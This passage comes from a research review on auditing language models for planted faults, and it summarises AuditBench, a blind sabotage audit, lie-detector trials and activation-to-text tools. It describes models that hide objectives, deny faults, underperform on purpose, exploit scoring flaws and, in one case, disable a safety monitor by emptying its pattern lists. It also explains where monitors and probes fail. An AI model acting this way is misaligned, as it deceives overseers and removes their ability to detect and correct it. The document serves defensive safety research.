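As an invented example, suppose tests put the chance of misalignment between 1% and 30%, and a misaligned model would succeed one time in a thousand. The risk is then between 0.001% and 0.03%, which is low even at the upper end. If a later model would succeed half the time, the same evidence about misalignment gives a risk between 0.5% and 15%. An argument that risk is low because capabilities are limited therefore has to be made again for each more capable model, and it doesn't show that any of them meets a requirement such as never trying to undermine oversight.

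METR's doubt about detection matters just as much. Suppose an auditor starts with a 20% chance that a model has a serious fault, and the tests then find nothing. If the tests would catch such a fault 90% of the time, the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8} \approx 2.4\%$$

If the tests would catch a fault only 30% of the time, the chance falls to 15%. The test results are the same in both cases, so the auditor needs separate evidence of how often the tests catch a real fault.

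## Trials on models with known faults

To learn how often an audit catches a real fault, researchers train a fault into a model and ask someone who doesn't know what it is to find it. They call such a model a *model organism*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study, and the exercise an *auditing game*. Because the researchers know which faults they trained in, they can count how many each method finds. If they also include models without a fault, they can count false alarms.

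Auditors in these games use two kinds of tool. *External* tools send text to the model and collect its output, while *internal* tools read or change its activations. Auditors can use either kind whether they start from a property or a behavior.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that objective. Three of four human teams discovered it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). In a later auditing game by Taylor and colleagues, external access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. People cannot repeat such a game once they have learned the answer, so Bricken and colleagues replaced the human auditors with AI agents, which can start each run with no information from earlier runs.

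### Fifty-six planted faults

Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to 56 models, all made from Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 faults, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each fault in some models with conversations that displayed it and in others with 40,000 invented documents that described it. The models often admitted their faults when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to confess. A milder method trained the model to imitate answers that revealed nothing, and a stronger one also penalized confessions.

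The auditor, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them described the fault. The agent ran 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

Three of the external tools change how the model produces text. *Text completion* has the model continue a passage outside the chat format, *prefilling* makes it begin its reply with chosen words, and *user sampling* has it write the user's next message. The agent either wrote the inputs for these tools itself or had another model write many varied ones.

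| Extra tool | Kind | Runs that found the fault |
|---|---|---|
| None, only chat | External | 35.5% |
| Any of the three, with the agent's own inputs | External | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion, with varied inputs | External | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with varied inputs | External | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with varied inputs | External | 51.6% |
| Steering toward honesty | Internal | 22.3% |

The other internal tools were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens (which turns activations into the words they most favor), activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations) and a second kind of steering. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessions, the five internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. With the stronger training against confessions, they lowered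 success by three to four percentage points.

The three best tools were no better than chat until another model wrote their inputs, so the gain seems to have come from the variety of inputs. These results therefore don't show that questioning a model is better than looking inside it. Most of the internal tools read activations from just 50 generic prompts. This may be why none of these tools helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, since a generic prompt doesn't come from such a researcher. Running the internal tools on the same varied inputs would be a fairer comparison.

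With user sampling, the agent found that fault in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models with the milder training. When the model wrote the user's messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated them. Internal tools did better with a model that was skeptical of AI regulation. The agent found this fault in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles, compared with 15 with the best external tools. The autoencoder showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, which gave the agent a subject to ask about.

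The agent often failed to use helpful evidence. One model wrote code that passed the tests without solving the programming problems. The autoencoder showed features for the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering toward honesty made the investigations worse, because it made models report faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads. A tool's score therefore depends partly on how well this agent used it.

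### A blind audit for sabotage

AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, because all 56 models had a fault and an agent with one right guess lost nothing for nine wrong ones. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two models without the planted fault, along with three trained to sabotage work at Anthropic but not to hide it from an audit. An automated agent called Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations, in which each model's behavior was scored, and a human auditor then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

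The auditor classified all five correctly, giving each saboteur more than a 97% chance of being one and each of the others less than 50%. In one conversation, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The saboteur made the functions that load the monitor's warning patterns return empty lists, which stopped the crashes but also stopped the monitor from detecting anything.

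The automated agent's report and average scores exposed only one of the three. The agent had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but this evidence was lost when it averaged and summarized thousands of conversations, many of which showed unrelated misbehavior. The human found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations, including those marked as bizarre.

Five models are too few to give a useful error rate. By the method in the previous section, three detections out of three are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 37%. Zero false alarms on two models is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. The trial shows that this kind of audit can catch open sabotage, but it doesn't provide the detection rate required for the argument about Anthropic's risk report.

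### Lie detectors on models trained to lie

A lie detector could help an auditor who asks a model about its faults and gets a false denial. In *Liars' Bench*, Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) found that detectors performed close to chance in many settings. Anthropic researchers had more success in November 2025 by simply asking a model, in a separate conversation, to classify its own statements. This gave AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.88, according to the summary *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*. General honesty training also raised the models' honesty from 27% to 65%.

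These scores are meaningful only if the models were lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that a model trained to call the sky green may have come to believe it, or may repeat the words by reflex. They surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. If a detector reports no lie in such a model, it may be correct even though the trial counts the result as a failure.

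They therefore trained 13 new models whose written reasoning states the hidden belief. One treats the user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it reasons that the user is female and writes "je suis allée", the feminine form. The training examples contained such reasoning, so the models might only be imitating it. To check, Cooney and colleagues wrote new tasks in which the belief would affect the response. The gender models acted on the belief in 60% of cases when trained from one base model and 78% when trained from a newer one.

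They compared four detectors on these models and on prompted lies:

- The *instruction probe* is the standard one from the section on honesty, trained on instructions to be honest or deceptive.
- The *unrelated-questions classifier* asks 50 yes-or-no questions on other subjects and uses the probabilities of the answers.
- The *did-you-lie probe* asks the model whether it lied and reads the activations at its yes-or-no answer.
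- The *reasoning judge* is another model that reads the written reasoning and the reply.

*Balanced accuracy* averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
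| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The cutoffs for these three detectors were meant to flag 1% of ordinary replies. If they also flagged 1% of the honest answers here, the instruction probe's balanced accuracy of 0.52 means it caught about 5% of the lies, and the did-you-lie probe's 0.65 means it caught about 31%. The two probes have the same AUROC, but the instruction probe's cutoff works much less well on these models.

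The reasoning judge scored 0.82 on the trained lies. But the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the model's belief, which favors a detector that reads the reasoning. This problem is hard to avoid. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a kind of lie detection, so researchers can only include lies they can detect somehow.

Cooney and colleagues also gave an untrained model the instructions behind the gender secret. The did-you-lie probe scored 0.85 on this prompted version, so training the secret into the model probably caused the probe's lower score on the trained version. The instruction probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were near chance even on the prompted version, so they seem unable to detect that kind of lie.

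A wrongly set cutoff can also distort published results. The original evaluation of the instruction probe reported that it caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the cutoff incorrectly. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

#### More training didn't produce a general detector

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether a transcript contained a lie, instead of fitting probes to the models' activations. They trained on about 200,000 examples collected from models that had answered differently under pressure than when asked neutrally. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds, barely better than asking the untrained models. They trained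 only a small set of weights added to each model, and training all the weights might generalize differently.

Whether training transferred to another behavior depended on surface resemblance. Training on models that denied being able to draw with text characters helped detect models that played chess badly on purpose, since both involve claiming an inability. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts and no special training. The labels were uncertain, though, since about a quarter changed when another model reviewed them.

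Probes' rankings can also reverse on new material. In a lie-detection contest described by the research group EleutherAI, each of the five probes tested ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies on at least one unfamiliar dataset. Unlike the probes, a model acting as a judge could use the context of the conversation and its own knowledge.

Internal access might still help when combined with reading the text. Suppose a judge catches 80 of 100 lies and a probe catches only 30. If the judge missed 10 of those 30, using both catches 90. According to Natarajan and colleagues, Parrack and colleagues (2025) compared text-reading monitors with and without a probe. Since such probes also flag fiction and role-play, an auditor should count the extra false alarms as well as the extra lies caught.

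### Comparing the starting points

Lie detectors start from a required property, honesty. The sabotage audit also started from a required property, that the model not sabotage Anthropic, but it searched only the model's outputs. Agents that chat with a model and follow up on odd answers start from observed behavior, as do agents that look through whatever features are active on generic prompts.

| Search | Starts from | Faults found | False alarms | Suspected fault needed in advance |
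|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie probes and unrelated questions (Cooney and colleagues) | Honesty | Balanced accuracy of 0.50 to 0.65 on trained lies | Cutoff set for 1% on ordinary replies | Yes, to ask about it |
| Scored conversations (Treutlein and colleagues) | No sabotage | 3 of 3 with a human, 1 of 3 without | 0 of 2 models | Yes |
| Chat and follow-up (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Odd answers | 35.5% of runs, up to 58.0% with varied inputs | Not measured | No |
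| Autoencoders and oracles (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Active features | 8 and 14 of 16 runs on the regulation fault, little help on the Anthropic one | Not measured | No |

A single test for honesty would not find every hidden fault, because a detector can only score what the model has said. To find the gender secret, an auditor has to ask the model whether it knows the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues wrote questions about each planted fault, which an auditor could do only for faults they had already thought of. A long list of questions would help, but every question adds a chance of a false alarm.

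The same limit affected Petri when Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent summaries of Petri's conversations. Petri's default instructions focus on dramatic situations such as opportunities for sabotage. With the summaries, the agent found the model that gave in to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But it found the model that withheld information to protect animals in only 37, down from 60. The agents that read the summaries asked the models about a third as many questions of their own, and half of these agents used those questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation.

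An auditor who starts from behavior doesn't have to guess the fault first, but someone has to check the findings. Sixteen runs of the AuditBench agent produce up to 160 guesses about one model, and the trial doesn't show how an auditor who doesn't know the answer would pick the right one. Identifying the right guess is easier with a stated property, which determines in advance what counts as a fault.

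The methods also differ in the work they require. Cooney and colleagues had to train the probes and the unrelated-questions classifier separately for each model, using examples labeled as honest or dishonest. A trained probe takes little compute to run, but checking its alarms may take a lot of work. If 100 of a million conversations contain a lie, a detector that catches 31% of lies and flags 1% of honest conversations raises about 10,000 alarms, of which 31 are real. Open-ended auditing needs no labels, but an agent or a person has to spend time on every model.

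No published trial described here separates the effect of the starting point from the effect of the tool. The lie detectors differ from the AuditBench agent in what they read, what they try to find and how researchers score them, so better results for one don't show that its starting point is better. A direct test would give every auditor the same tools and the same models, including some without faults. Half the auditors would start with a list of requirements and the other half with a few unexplained odd answers. Only some of the faults should violate a listed requirement, because the list is likely to help auditors find those faults and may distract them from the rest.

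### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Planted faults are probably too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. An agent that compared activations before and after such training could identify what the training was about better than one that only asked questions. A fault that developed throughout training might not leave such a concentrated trace. The way faults were planted may also have helped some external tools. Text completion worked especially well on models trained on documents, and the users who said they worked at Anthropic came from the kind of conversations used in training.

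The same doubt applies to probes for sleeper agents. Anthropic built them in 2024 using only a general question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, followed by "yes" or "no". The probes worked across several base models, triggers and training methods because these models strongly represented whether a prompt would set off the bad behavior. Anthropic left open whether a model that became deceptive naturally would represent this as strongly.

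Planted faults can also be too hard to find. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess to the planted faults, which developers may never do with a natural fault. In the sabotage audit, the saboteurs were harder to distinguish because even the two models without the planted fault misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models. The automated agent would have caught all three saboteurs if they had been compared with the released Sonnet 4.5.

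One reply is to plant faults in many ways and check whether the conclusions still hold. In AuditBench, they often didn't. Average success across tools was 51.3% on models that were trained on documents and had the milder resistance to confession, and 22.2% on models that were trained on conversations and had the stronger resistance. That gap is larger than the gain from the best tool. The internal tools helped on the easier group but hurt on the harder one, so whether they would help with a natural fault depends on which group it resembles, which is unknown.

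Training models specifically to defeat the detectors would be a tougher test, and Cooney and colleagues consider it an important next step. After an incident reveals a fault in a model, researchers could also give that model to auditors who haven't heard about the incident and count how many find the fault. Nobody would have to plant a fault, but the test would cover only faults that somebody had noticed.

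### Turning activations into text

Some newer internal tools suit an open-ended search because they describe activations in ordinary words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how the natural language autoencoders in Anthropic's incident investigations work. One language model, the verbalizer $V$, turns an activation $h$ into a description. Another, the reconstructor $R$, tries to recover the activation from that description alone:

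$$h \;\xrightarrow{\;V\;}\; \text{description} \;\xrightarrow{\;R\;}\; \hat{h}$$

Training rewards the pair when $\hat{h}$ is close to $h$. Leaving out important information makes the reconstruction worse, so training pushes the verbalizer to include it. But the reward doesn't require the description to be true. If the verbalizer wrote "blue" whenever the model took a situation for a test, and the reconstructor had learned to interpret "blue" that way, the reconstruction would be just as good. In practice, the descriptions were readable and became more informative during training.

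Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model classed its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The researchers confirmed their case studies with other methods. On an automated benchmark in which agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, those with the tool did better than those using baseline methods, and could succeed even without the model's training data. Internal access can therefore help an auditor who has no particular fault in mind, although this benchmark again used a planted fault.

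Anthropic has since reorganized its interpretability research around uses like this. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus on fully explaining how networks work but now favors research that can improve safety within about 18 months. A full explanation has proved difficult, and translating activations into text is proving practical. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

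One reason for the change is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The reasoning judge, which was the best detector in the trial of trained lies, depends on written reasoning.

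Anthropic now uses tools that translate activations into text as the basis for monitors on deployed models, but Lindsey says the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Monitoring is harder than auditing because a monitor reads far more conversations, and people can follow up on only a small share of them. An auditor who reads a false description can question the model further and drop the idea.
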